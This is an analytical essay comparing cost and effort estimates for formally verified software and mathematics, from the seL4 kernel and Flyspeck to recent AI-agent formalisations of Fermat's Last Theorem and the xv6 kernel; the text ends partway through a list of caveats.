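Writers quote anything from 8 to 25 person-years for seL4. The figures are mostly consistent, but they count different things.

| Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 25 person-years | The whole project, including exploratory work and models that the proof never used |
| 22.7 | Design, code, proof and tools |
| 20 | Proof and tools, without design and code |
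| 11 or 12 | Proof specific to seL4 |
| 8 | A forecast for designing and proving a similar new kernel |

The figure of 25 comes from the project's early accounts, including Klein's 2010 overview, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. A post on the seL4 mailing list recommends the 2014 paper as the authority instead. Its writer was responding to a magazine article that reported that verified software costs 25 times as much as unverified software, and could not work out where that factor came from.

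Costs per line are harder to reconcile because they also depend on the cost of a person-year. The first three rows below are from Klein and the last two from the 2014 paper. The third column assumes that both sources divided the total by 8,700 lines.

| Cost per line | Person-years | Implied cost of a person-year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 25 | $244,000 | Spent |
| Under $350 | 12 | Under $254,000 | Spent |
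| $230 | 8 to 10 | $200,000 to $250,000 | Forecast |
| $362 | 22.7 | $139,000 | Spent |
| $127 | 8 | $138,000 | Forecast |

Between 2010 and 2014 the cost per line fell by almost half, from $700 to $362, but the effort behind it fell by only 9%. The rest of the drop comes from a lower price per person-year. If Klein divided by the 7,500 verified lines, he priced a person-year at about $210,000, which is still much higher than the later figure. "Under $350" and "$362" are close only by coincidence, since the second figure covers nearly twice as much work at a little over half the price per person-year.

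Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, put the cost at less than $400 per line, "not counting one-off investments into tools and proof libraries", in a 2016 post on his blog microkerneldude, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*. But the $362 figure does include those investments. Without the 9 person-years spent on tools, it would be about $220. The same post attributes the $1,000 figure to Green Hills, which makes a competing high-assurance kernel and was estimating the full cost of its own product, including certification.

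The range of $200 to $400 comes from *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics. The paper presents it as the then-current cost of verified critical code. It cites $362 for seL4's correctness and $78 for its security, a total of $440, which is above the range. The $200 is the paper's estimate of what a repeat would cost.

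Person-years are the safer unit for a forecast. The most useful single figure is probably 13.7 person-years, the effort that seL4 itself, including design and code, would take a team that already has its tools.

### The search for a predictor

The team had a version history going back to 2004, so it could look for something measurable early in a project that predicts the cost of the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues summarise three studies in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*.

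One study compared the size of the specification with the size of the C code for each operation that the kernel offers. The two rose together almost in a straight line, with a correlation of about 0.9. COSMIC, a modern variant of function points, had a correlation with code size of only 0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

In *Productivity for Proof Engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found a roughly linear relation between the size of the seL4 proofs and the effort of writing them, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in effort. The ledger similarly shows that the team wrote about 13,800 lines per person-year in the proof of the design and 18,300 in the proof of the C code. Lines of proof are therefore a fair measure of effort, at least within one team, but nobody knows how many lines a proof will have before writing it.

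The third study, *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), tried to fill that gap. It analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, from six proof developments. Four were parts of seL4, and the other two came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs.

The study measured the size of a statement by counting the definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those definitions use, with each counted once. It measured the size of a proof by counting its lines, including those of every lemma it relied on within the same development. In each of the six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size.

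*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives the fitted curves. The fit is much better with an "idealised" statement size, which ignores any definition that the proof never uses. For example, if C is a proposition built from 303 definitions, the statement "C or not C" has a raw size of 305, but its idealised size is 2 because its proof doesn't depend on what C means.

The table shows the share of variation each curve accounts for (R²). The last two columns test the curves on the final theorem of each development, which is the one a customer would pay for. The last column is the fitted equation's prediction from the idealised size of that theorem.

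| Development | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size | Actual lines for final theorem | Lines from fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 32,214 | 34,900 |
| seL4 design meets specification | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 67,856 | 57,100 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 8,116 | 6,100 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 19,579 | 9,200 |
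| JinjaThreads (Java-like programs with threads) | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 39,821 | 16,900 |
| Solver for logic problems | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 21,788 | 9,200 |

The curves are too low for five of the six final theorems, and for three of them the real proof is more than twice as long as the curve implies. These errors are on the data used to fit the curves, so a true forecast would probably be less accurate.

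The idealised size can be measured only once the proof is finished, as Matichuk points out, so it can't be used to forecast. Klein and colleagues suggest that an engineer could approximate it by pruning obviously irrelevant definitions, which is plausible but untested. The lemmas are also not independent observations, because the size of a large lemma's proof includes the proofs of all the smaller lemmas it depends on. The fit therefore looks stronger than it would if the 15,018 lemmas were independent.

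The biggest obstacle is that each development has its own curve. The coefficient on the squared term ranges from 0.006 for the integrity proof to 4.1 for the logic solver, a factor of nearly 700, and it varies by a factor of seven even within seL4. A team could fit a curve to its own early lemmas and update it as the work goes on, but a curve from another project is nearly useless for setting a budget.

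A later study of the whole archive found that a square law fit well in only about 50 of roughly 200 articles, though software proofs were over-represented among those 50. So the pattern seems to hold for software proofs but not for proofs in general.

### What a square law does to large systems

If proof size grows with the square of statement size, a statement ten times larger needs a proof a hundred times longer. This might happen because each function has to be checked against each invariant. A kernel with 80 invariants and 100 functions needs 8,000 checks, and one ten times larger, with 800 invariants and 1,000 functions, needs 800,000. Most of the checks are trivial, but someone still has to get the proof assistant to accept them.

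If proof effort grows with the square of code size, ten times the code would raise seL4's proof effort from 11 person-years to about 1,100. Under COCOMO II's nominal exponent, ordinary development takes 12.6 times the effort for ten times the code. The exponent of 2 is far above 1.49, the top of the range that researchers have fitted to ordinary projects.

The fitted curves also contain linear and constant terms, so they don't give exactly a hundredfold increase. When statement size goes from 100 to 1,000, the curve for seL4's invariants rises by a factor of about 420, from 93 lines to 39,000, and the curve for its design proof by a factor of about 48. Both curves describe the same kernel and the same team, so "a hundredfold" is a rough guide at best.

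Splitting a system into independent parts should greatly reduce the effort of verifying it. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Heiser calculates that if the effort of verifying a specification of size S is proportional to S², then dividing it into k equal modules makes the effort proportional to k × (S/k)², or S²/k. A system ten times the size of seL4, made of ten seL4-sized modules, would need 110 person-years of proof instead of 1,100. Heiser warns that this is heavily simplified, because the modules' specifications will add up to more than the specification of the whole, and someone has to prove that the modules work together.

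The saving also requires a system that can be split into separate parts. Heiser doubts that a microkernel can be split this way, because the designers of a good one have already moved everything separable out of it. Nearly every part of seL4 depends on the others. Klein expected ordinary applications to be much better candidates.

A little evidence suggests he was right. The same group designed Cogent, a restricted programming language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is faithful to the source. They used it to write a file system and verified two of its operations. This took 0.69 person-months per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. But the two operations total only about 500 lines, and under a square law small pieces of code take less effort per line anyway. The larger operation needed 19 lines of proof per line of code, about the same as seL4. Heiser also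 credits the result to both the new language and the file system's more modular design, so it doesn't show how much effort modularity alone saves.

Another way to avoid the square law is to verify less code. Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs several copies of Linux, each with about a million lines. Because seL4 keeps these copies apart, the team has to trust only seL4 and a component of about 2,000 lines. Boehm and colleagues recommended the same saving for trusted code, and here the kernel's proof provides much of the justification for the separation.

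### Forecasts and what happened

The team's best-known forecast, made soon after finishing, was that a similar kernel built with the same methods would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. Klein's estimate for the same team was "10, maybe 8", and Trustworthy Systems said less than 10. The team reasoned, sensibly, that the 9 person-years spent on tools would not recur and that experience would cut the remaining 11 person-years of proof to 6.

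Nobody seems to have tested the forecast that a repeat would cost about a third as much as the original. Heiser wrote in 2025 that all the supposedly similar systems he had seen made major simplifications that reduced their generality or speed. He did not expect anyone to verify a truly comparable system at much lower cost soon. That seems to conflict with the forecast, unless he meant only the cost excluding tools. He wrote this before AI agents worked on verifying xv6, a small teaching kernel.

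The team also forecast that the cost gap between verified and ordinary software would close. In the 2014 paper, they estimated that verified software cost about twice as much as ordinary software, and expected better automation to halve its cost "in the near future". In 2016 Heiser put the gap at a factor of two to three and was confident of eliminating it "in a few years". A year later, Klein and colleagues put the gap at a factor of five.

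The factors of two and five compare different figures with SLOCCount's estimate of 4 person-years for unverified code, so the gap had not widened. The factor of two uses the forecast of 8 person-years for a repeat, and the factor of five uses roughly what the team actually spent. If the second comparison replaced SLOCCount's estimate with the 2.2 person-years that seL4's design and code took, the factor would be ten. By 2025 Heiser was describing automatic proof tools as cheap when they work but very limited in the complexity they can handle, so the forecast of a few years was wrong.

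New features have taken a long time to reach the verified version of the kernel. In 2017 Klein and colleagues listed real-time scheduling among seL4's recent additions. This feature matters for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), which run life-critical and ordinary software on one processor. The proof of the MCS variant for RISC-V processors was not complete until June 2026, nine years later. The proof could have taken little work, since a team may set a proof aside to do something else, but a customer who needed the feature with its proof had to wait.

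### The cost of upkeep

Each change to the kernel can break proofs that depended on the old behaviour. The team automatically reruns all its proofs after each change to find which ones have failed. This is an advantage over certification, but someone still has to repair the proofs.

| Change | Size of the change | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
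| System call that batches existing ones | A day to design and write | Under a week |
| Fast path for sending messages | Substantial, but local | 5 person-months |
| Redesigned scheduler | Many small changes across the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the Haskell and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

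Adding reply capabilities was the change that took a lot of work. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives a program the right to use an object. A reply capability is a single-use token that lets a program answer a message it has just received. The kernel creates it on the spot and deletes it after use. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that. Some properties that the new code needed did not hold, so the team had to change the invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

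Klein and colleagues put the person-year spent re-verifying the change at 17% of the original proof effort. One person-year is 17% of about 6, so they were probably comparing it with the effort up to that point, not with the final 11 person-years. Either way, re-verification took more effort per line than the original proof. It covered at most 435 changed lines in a person-year, compared with about 680 lines of C per person-year for the original.

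The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor of the effort it takes. The optimisations and the batching call took little effort because they did not change the kernel's invariants. Klein and colleagues suggest counting how many lemmas mention the definitions that a change touches. This count would be easy to compute before starting work, but they had not yet tested it.

A verified kernel no longer needs fixes for coding errors in the verified part, which partly offsets the cost of its upkeep. Proving the C code correct uncovered 144 bugs, in addition to the 16 already found through testing and early use. An ordinary kernel would have shipped with many of those bugs, and its owners would have paid for them later. Published development costs for unverified kernels usually omit that expense.

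The proof that needs maintaining has also grown, from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to 500,000 in 2015 and more than 600,000 by 2017, while the kernel stayed at around 10,000 lines. A budget for high assurance needs to include maintenance from the first year, and the seL4 record suggests that one or two badly placed features could each take a person-year.

### Other verified systems

Other teams have since verified systems of similar size. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does, took about 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, according to its developers. IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project that verified two distributed systems, took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. Both efforts were well below seL4's total, but the systems do different jobs and the proofs establish different properties.

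Heiser's 2025 post gives comparable line counts for several systems. CertiKOS is a kernel that can run on several processors at once, SeKVM isolates virtual machines from one another, and Ironclad is a set of secure applications from Microsoft Research. CertiKOS and SeKVM have hand-guided proofs, like seL4, and Ironclad used an automatic prover.

The last two columns give predictions for each system based on seL4 alone. One scales seL4's proof in proportion to the size of the code, and the other in proportion to the square of the size of the specification.

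| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Predicted from code | Predicted from specification squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | – | – |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 126,000 | 13,000 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 74,000 | 20,000 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 136,000 | 84,000 |

Neither rule works reliably. The square law predicts SeKVM well but is off by a factor of seven for CertiKOS. Scaling with code is fairly close for CertiKOS but three times too high for SeKVM. Both rules overestimate Ironclad, as expected for a system verified with an automatic prover. Heiser objects strongly to comparing systems by lines of proof per line of code, because a weak specification makes any proof short. He is right about that, but three systems are too few to show that his preferred measure forecasts better.

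All of these projects finished, but some others did not. One of the earliest, UCLA Secure Unix in the late 1970s, spent 5 person-years and completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs about the code. At that rate, the remaining proofs could have taken up to 20 more person-years. Verisoft XT, a much later German project, set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine. In 2010 Klein credited the project with showing that the technology could handle tens of thousands of lines of concurrent C. By 2014 its team had abandoned the Hyper-V proof and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised substitute.

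Matichuk's curves, like the table above, cover only completed proofs, so they have the same limitation as the IT samples that left out cancelled projects. The omission may matter more for proofs, because a half-finished IT system can sometimes be cut down to something useful, while an incomplete proof leaves open whether the unproved part of the code is correct.

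## Forecasts for computer-checked mathematics: Flyspeck and Fermat's Last Theorem

Two verified kernels can have proofs of quite different properties, so it is hard to compare the teams' performance. Large proofs in mathematics are easier to compare with their forecasts because everyone agrees on the theorem before work begins, the proof assistant either accepts or rejects the finished proof, and some project leaders published estimates years ahead.

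### Flyspeck

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with 300 pages of text and a large amount of computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and then gave up from exhaustion. In response, Hales launched Flyspeck in 2003 to produce a version that a computer could check in full. He estimated that it would take about 20 person-years.

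The Flyspeck team finished in 2014 with about half a million lines of proof. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, puts the effort at "an estimated 20 work years".

The exact match is a little suspicious, because the final figure is also an estimate and covers groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi as well as independent contributors. Hales may also have had his original number in mind. Still, 20 person-years is plausible. At the rates the seL4 team achieved in its two main proofs, Flyspeck's half a million lines would take 27 to 36 person-years, and some of those lines were probably easier. The forecast was at least the right order of magnitude, which is better than most estimates in the software record.

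It was partly luck, because the team finished a very different proof from the one Hales had in mind. As he made the text precise enough for a computer, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing up the space around the balls. Hales rebuilt the proof on Marchal's idea, which shortened the text but lengthened the calculations. The team also replaced all of the roughly one thousand inequalities that the computer had to check. Hales's team couldn't reduce the scope of the project, as a software team in trouble can by delivering fewer features, so it could only look for an easier way to prove the same theorem.

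Even Flyspeck's completion is slightly ambiguous. The proof's classification of certain graphs is in Isabelle, and the rest is in another proof assistant, HOL Light. Someone translated the Isabelle result by hand into HOL Light, where the rest of the proof assumes it. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project.

### One week per page

Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a proof assistant can check every step. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005), Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that writing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about half a day and that formalising it takes about one 40-hour working week, ten times as long.

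They did not explain where the week came from, but an earlier note gives a similar figure and shows its working. Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, started from two data points. A project at Nijmegen, his own university, had produced a megabyte of formal text in about 3 person-years. Contributors to the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, took about 2 person-years per megabyte. He settled on 2.5. A textbook page is about 3 kilobytes, and formal text is about four times as long as the original, so:

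3 KB × 4 × (2.5 person-years ÷ 1,024 KB) = 0.029 person-years per page

That is about 53 hours, or 1.3 working weeks. The Mizar figure alone gives 43 hours and the Nijmegen figure alone gives 64.

Wiedijk used the calculation to argue that a library covering an undergraduate degree would take about 140 person-years, too much for any small group. The calculation was a reasonable basis for that argument, but it is much less reliable for a single theorem. For example, the Nijmegen project took three people two years to formalise the fundamental theorem of algebra. At about the same time, John Harrison formalised it alone in a few days. Barendregt and Wiedijk attribute most of the difference to Harrison's extensive library of reusable results. In the other direction, Wiedijk notes that a textbook might pass over the Jordan curve theorem in a few lines, while Mizar users had spent about 4 person-years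 on it without finishing.

Flyspeck is a rough test of the rule on research mathematics. It took twenty person-years to formalise 300 pages, or about 122 hours per page, including the work on the computer calculations. That is three times the textbook rate, so the rule seems to have been right to within about that factor for human formalisers, on harder material and nearly a decade later.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

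Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, completed with help from Richard Taylor. Their papers total about 150 pages, but the full argument, including the earlier work they rely on, runs to 2,000 or 3,000 pages.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, applied in 2023 for funding to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, which meant formalising roughly the material of the 1990s papers and assuming the results they cite. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave him £1 million over five years. In *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) said in June that the project had been running for just over eight months, so it should end in late 2029.

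In April 2026, Buzzard updated his forecast in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard 2026). He was still confident of reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s by 2029, but could not see a path to the complete proof by then. He knew that AI agents had improved a lot. A group at Meta had just used 13,000 of them to formalise a 700-page textbook in a week for $100,000, or about $143 a page. But he objected that companies had chosen projects whose definitions were simple or already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem needs many complicated definitions that Mathlib lacked. When he asked an AI to write one of them, it took three attempts to get it nearly right.

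The proof was complete about four months later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 4 September 2026 that a team of Claude agents had written it in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August.

| | Buzzard's project | Anthropic's run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s | Prove the whole theorem |
| Time | Five years from late 2024 | 11 days |
| Cost | £1 million grant | About 6 billion output tokens, price not published |
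| Proof followed | A modern one | A 1995 simplification of Wiles's |
| Other results | Additions to Mathlib and a guide that people can explore | 13 million lines that Mathlib would not accept in their present form |

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run's agents built on Mathlib, which had taken its contributors more than eight years. They followed the plan of Buzzard's project for the opening steps, and adapted 106 files from that project and from flt-regular, an earlier human formalisation of some cases of the theorem. They proved deep results only in the special cases that the argument needed. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal, though they occasionally told the agents what to prioritise.

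The 11-day figure also excludes Anthropic's first attempts, which failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved. The later run succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared map of proved and unproved statements. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts, but Anthropic did not report their cost separately.

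It also did not give a price for the run. At an assumed $25 per million, six billion output tokens would cost $150,000, plus an unknown amount for the text that the agents read. At Meta's rate per page, 2,000 to 3,000 pages would cost about $290,000 to $430,000. Both estimates are well below Buzzard's grant, but they are guesses about an unreleased model. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and wondered whether it had spent more than he had.

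Buzzard's forecast for his own project may still turn out to be right, but he was wrong about what anyone could do by 2029. Extrapolating from page counts, a much cruder method, would have done better. Meta's agents had formalised 700 pages in a week, so 2,000 to 3,000 pages should take three or four weeks. Buzzard considered roughly this argument in his talk and treated it as a joke. He had good reasons, since he knew exactly which definitions were missing, but reference-class forecasting is meant to correct this reliance on detailed knowledge of a project over the record of similar work. One success doesn't show that page counts are usually the better guide.

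The agents were also too pessimistic about their own work. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient of the proof, but they finished it that evening. On the fourth day, they had estimated that another ingredient, Ribet's level-lowering theorem, would take months, but they proved the case they needed a week later. Perhaps they had learned from people how long such proofs take.

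### The Navier–Stokes calculation

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. It also released a version in Lean. John D. Cook, a mathematician and consultant, used this to show how far the cost of formalising had fallen. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, applied the 2005 rule to the 166-page paper and assumed that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page:

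166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 person-hours

That is about 73 person-years. OpenAI took 17 hours, so Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude.

The factor of 20 is the weakest input. Cook justifies it by noting, correctly, that research papers are denser than textbooks and can cite anything published before them, but he offers no measurement. Flyspeck's 122 hours per page suggests a factor of three. Buzzard's grant implies a similar factor. If a researcher costs £80,000 a year, £1 million buys 12.5 person-years, or about 150 hours for each of 150 pages, though volunteers also contribute and the project has other goals.

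| Hours per page | Where the figure comes from | Person-hours for 166 pages | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Textbook rule | 6,640 | $0.7 million |
| 122 | Flyspeck | 20,200 | $2.0 million |
| 800 | Cook's factor of 20 | 132,800 | $13.3 million |

The larger problem is that the comparison sets 132,800 hours of labour against 17 hours of elapsed time. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the 17 hours cover both writing and checking the Lean proof, with GPT-6 Astra doing the work. If many agents worked in parallel, the total machine time was much longer. In principle, about 7,800 people working in parallel could also supply 132,800 hours of labour in 17 hours.

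Comparing money would be fairer, but the cost of the formalisation is not public. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Most of that was presumably spent on finding the proof, which took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. A reader of Cook's post guessed that the Lean work alone used $1 million to $2 million of computing, the equivalent of roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that guess, the saving is about tenfold with Cook's factor of 20, but close to nothing with Flyspeck's rate.

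However, the guess looks too high. The Fermat run used 2 to 3 million output tokens per page of mathematics. At that rate, 166 pages would take 330 to 500 million tokens, or around $10,000 at $25 per million. A research page may need many times more tokens, and a company in a hurry may waste many. So the saving in money could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold. The saving in calendar time is much more certain, since even 6,640 hours of labour would have kept a team of five busy for most of a year.

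### How the rate failed

The page-per-week rule was a decent guide to human work for about twenty years, and people might still need about a week per page if they worked without AI. But people no longer have to do the work, and a rate in person-hours cannot be used to predict that change. The rule looks more trustworthy each year as its records grow, even though they all describe work done without AI.

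The warning signs appeared so late and so close together that a forecaster who checked the rate once a year could have missed the whole change. In 2023, Buzzard considered translating ordinary mathematics into Lean by machine a difficult problem with key ingredients missing. In March 2026, agents formalised the 700-page textbook and a prize-winning result on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about a week each. The Fermat proof followed in August.

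Forecasts for high-assurance work that use a cost per line of proof from seL4, or from any project staffed by people, should state the date of that figure and who or what did the work. The figure is probably still useful for the work that people keep doing. For the work that agents take over, a few runs from the past few months are likely to be a better guide than decades of person-year data.

### How far mathematics resembles software

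Mathematics is a favourable case for agents, mainly because what they should prove is easy to state. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. The agents wrote a huge number of definitions on the way to the proof. An error in one could hold up the work but could not make the final theorem false, because Lean checks every step down to the axioms. A reviewer therefore has very little to read, whereas the seL4 specification has thousands of handwritten lines, any of which could be wrong. One reader of Cook's post made this point about his suggestion to verify security policies and smart contracts. Even if proofs become cheaper, people still have the expensive job of deciding what to prove.

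The agents also had a reliable proof to work from. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that it was correct, and textbooks and papers spelled out most of its steps. Programs rarely come with a written argument that they are correct, and often they aren't. When a proof attempt exposes a bug, as happened many times with seL4, someone has to fix the program before the proof can continue.

One part of Flyspeck was very much like verifying existing software. The proof depended partly on an old Java program for generating graphs, which Hales had written with no thought of proving it correct. He found verifying it very unpleasant, partly because it stored the same information in several places and he had to prove that the copies always agreed. He concluded that nobody should verify code unless its programmer wrote it with verification in mind. Most existing software was not written that way, though an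 AI agent that writes a program and its proof together could meet this condition.

In other ways, software may be easier to verify than mathematics. Barendregt and Wiedijk describe proofs about programs as long and boring, with many nested cases, and proofs in mathematics as deeper. Agents should be good at long and boring work. Cook also expects most practical verification to be easier than formalising research mathematics, and easier to justify financially.

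Upkeep is the largest remaining difference. A proved theorem stays the same, although its proof may need repairs when the library beneath it changes, as Flyspeck's did after Harrison reorganised part of HOL Light. A program's requirements also change, and each change can mean rerunning every proof, as it does for seL4. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. That is tolerable for a theorem that needs checking only a few times, but it would be a serious recurring burden for software that changes every week.

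## Proving the xv6 kernel correct with AI agents

An operating-system kernel tests whether agents can make high-assurance software cheap better than a theorem does, because people have to decide what a kernel should do and keep changing its code. xv6 is a small Unix-like system used for teaching at MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, slightly fewer than seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how the two of them used AI agents to prove the xv6 kernel correct in 102 days, with a Rocq proof of about 1.6 million lines. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with up to eight sessions at once.

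### What the theorem covers

The xv6 proof is about the compiled kernel, whereas seL4's original proof is about C code. It covers 8,725 machine instructions running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer. RISC-V is an open processor standard, and the organisation behind it has adopted a formal model of how a processor executes each instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, the serial console and power failures.

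The proof method, concurrent separation logic, treats memory and registers as things that code can own. For example, two processor cores might each add 1 to a shared counter protected by a lock. A core owns the counter while it holds the lock, and no other code can touch the counter during that time, so a proof about the addition can ignore the other core, interrupts and the disk. Each function has a specification listing what it must own before it runs and what it hands back. A final theorem combines the separate proofs into one statement about the whole machine, covering every order in which the cores and devices might act.

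That statement is about what appears on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors, such as a message that the echo program failed to start. The theorem covers seven programs, including the shell, as well as commands that save output to a file or feed it to another program, and it holds even if the power fails at any moment. It rests on more general results about the kernel, namely that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent whenever the power fails.

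The theorem has several gaps:

- It restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a system that hung forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds.
- Unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, it does not rule out one program learning another's data.
- It makes no promise about the output after some commands, such as one that overwrites the shell's own file, although the kernel itself stays intact.
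- It is only as good as the hardware model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. The most serious was that their model disk handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and had to redo the proof of the disk driver.

To understand exactly what the theorem promises, a reviewer would have to read 4,627 lines of definitions, but not the proof. Of those lines, 1,591 describe the permitted behaviour and most of the rest describe the machine. The total is close to the 4,900 handwritten lines of seL4's specification. The processor model adds about 21,000 lines, though other people also use and check it.

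### The metered effort and the bill

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code's session transcripts to count what the agents used. The figures are somewhat low because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and about 9% of the sessions are missing.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Prompts typed by people | 6,058, totalling 160,091 words |
| Agent running time | 2,153 hours |
| Output tokens (text the agents wrote) | 235 million |
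| Input tokens (text the agents read) | 174.3 billion |
| Input tokens read from cache | 171.8 billion |

Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". The long ones mostly specified which abstraction an agent should use or rejected one it had proposed. Together, the prompts are about three times as long as the paper.

The input is so large because an agent rereads the conversation so far at each step. On average, the agents read about 356,000 tokens for each message and wrote about 480. "Cached" text is text that a provider has recently processed and stored, and providers charge much less for reading it again.

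Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for several Claude Max subscriptions, plus an unstated amount for cloud machines. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), Max costs $100 to $200 a month, so $3,000 would pay for three or four $200 plans throughout the project.

A customer who paid by the token would have faced a much larger bill. The table estimates that bill by multiplying the token counts by the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for Fable 5.2, in its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Fable models to lead large tasks and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models for narrower ones, but do not report how many tokens each model used, so each row prices all the tokens at one model's rates.

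| Model | Cached input | Other input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $34,400 | $5,000 | $2,400 | $41,700 |
| Opus 5.5 | $34,400 | $10,000 | $4,700 | $49,100 |
| Fable 5.2 | $34,400 | $20,000 | $9,400 | $63,800 |
| Opus 5 (older) | $85,900 | $12,500 | $5,900 | $104,300 |

At current prices, the metered cost is at least 14 to 21 times what the two of them paid. At the rates for Opus 5, which was the default model for Max subscribers when it came out, it is about 35 times what they paid. The true totals would be somewhat higher, because some sessions are missing and Anthropic charges extra for storing text in the cache.

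Most of the cost comes from agents rereading text. At Opus 5.5 rates, output is about a tenth of the bill, and without caching the input alone would have cost about $700,000. For the Fermat run, Anthropic published only the output tokens. If those agents reread text at a similar rate, the $150,000 estimated for their output could be only about a tenth of the metered cost.

It is unclear which price a forecaster should use. The subscription price may be below what the work costs Anthropic, and the metered price is probably well above it. But subscriptions have usage limits, and Anthropic can change the terms, so the metered price seems the safer assumption for a company that plans to run hundreds of agents. Metered prices also change quickly. The same tokens cost less than half as much on Opus 5.5 as on Opus 5.

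### What seL4's rates would have predicted

seL4's specifications, proofs and tools took 20.5 person-years. Dividing by its 7,500 verified lines and multiplying by xv6's 6,657 gives a forecast of about 18 person-years. Other reasonable choices of total and line count give 16 to 20. The two kernels are so close in size that the disputed scale exponent hardly matters, and even a square law gives 16.

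Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report their own hours. If both worked full time for all 102 days, they spent 6.7 person-months, or 0.56 person-years. That allows about ten minutes per prompt, including time to read the results and think, which seems plausible. On that assumption, the forecast was a little over thirty times the actual effort.

At $15,000 per person-month, the rate used for the certified systems, their time was worth about $100,000. Adding the Opus 5.5 bill brings the total to about $22 per line of kernel code, compared with about $490 per line for seL4 at the same rate. People's time makes up about two-thirds of the xv6 total if tokens are metered, and nearly all of it if they are covered by subscriptions.

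Several differences between the projects exaggerate the saving:

- **Expertise.** Kaashoek is one of the authors of xv6, and both men had worked on verified file systems for more than a decade. A team new to the code or to this kind of proof would probably need much longer.
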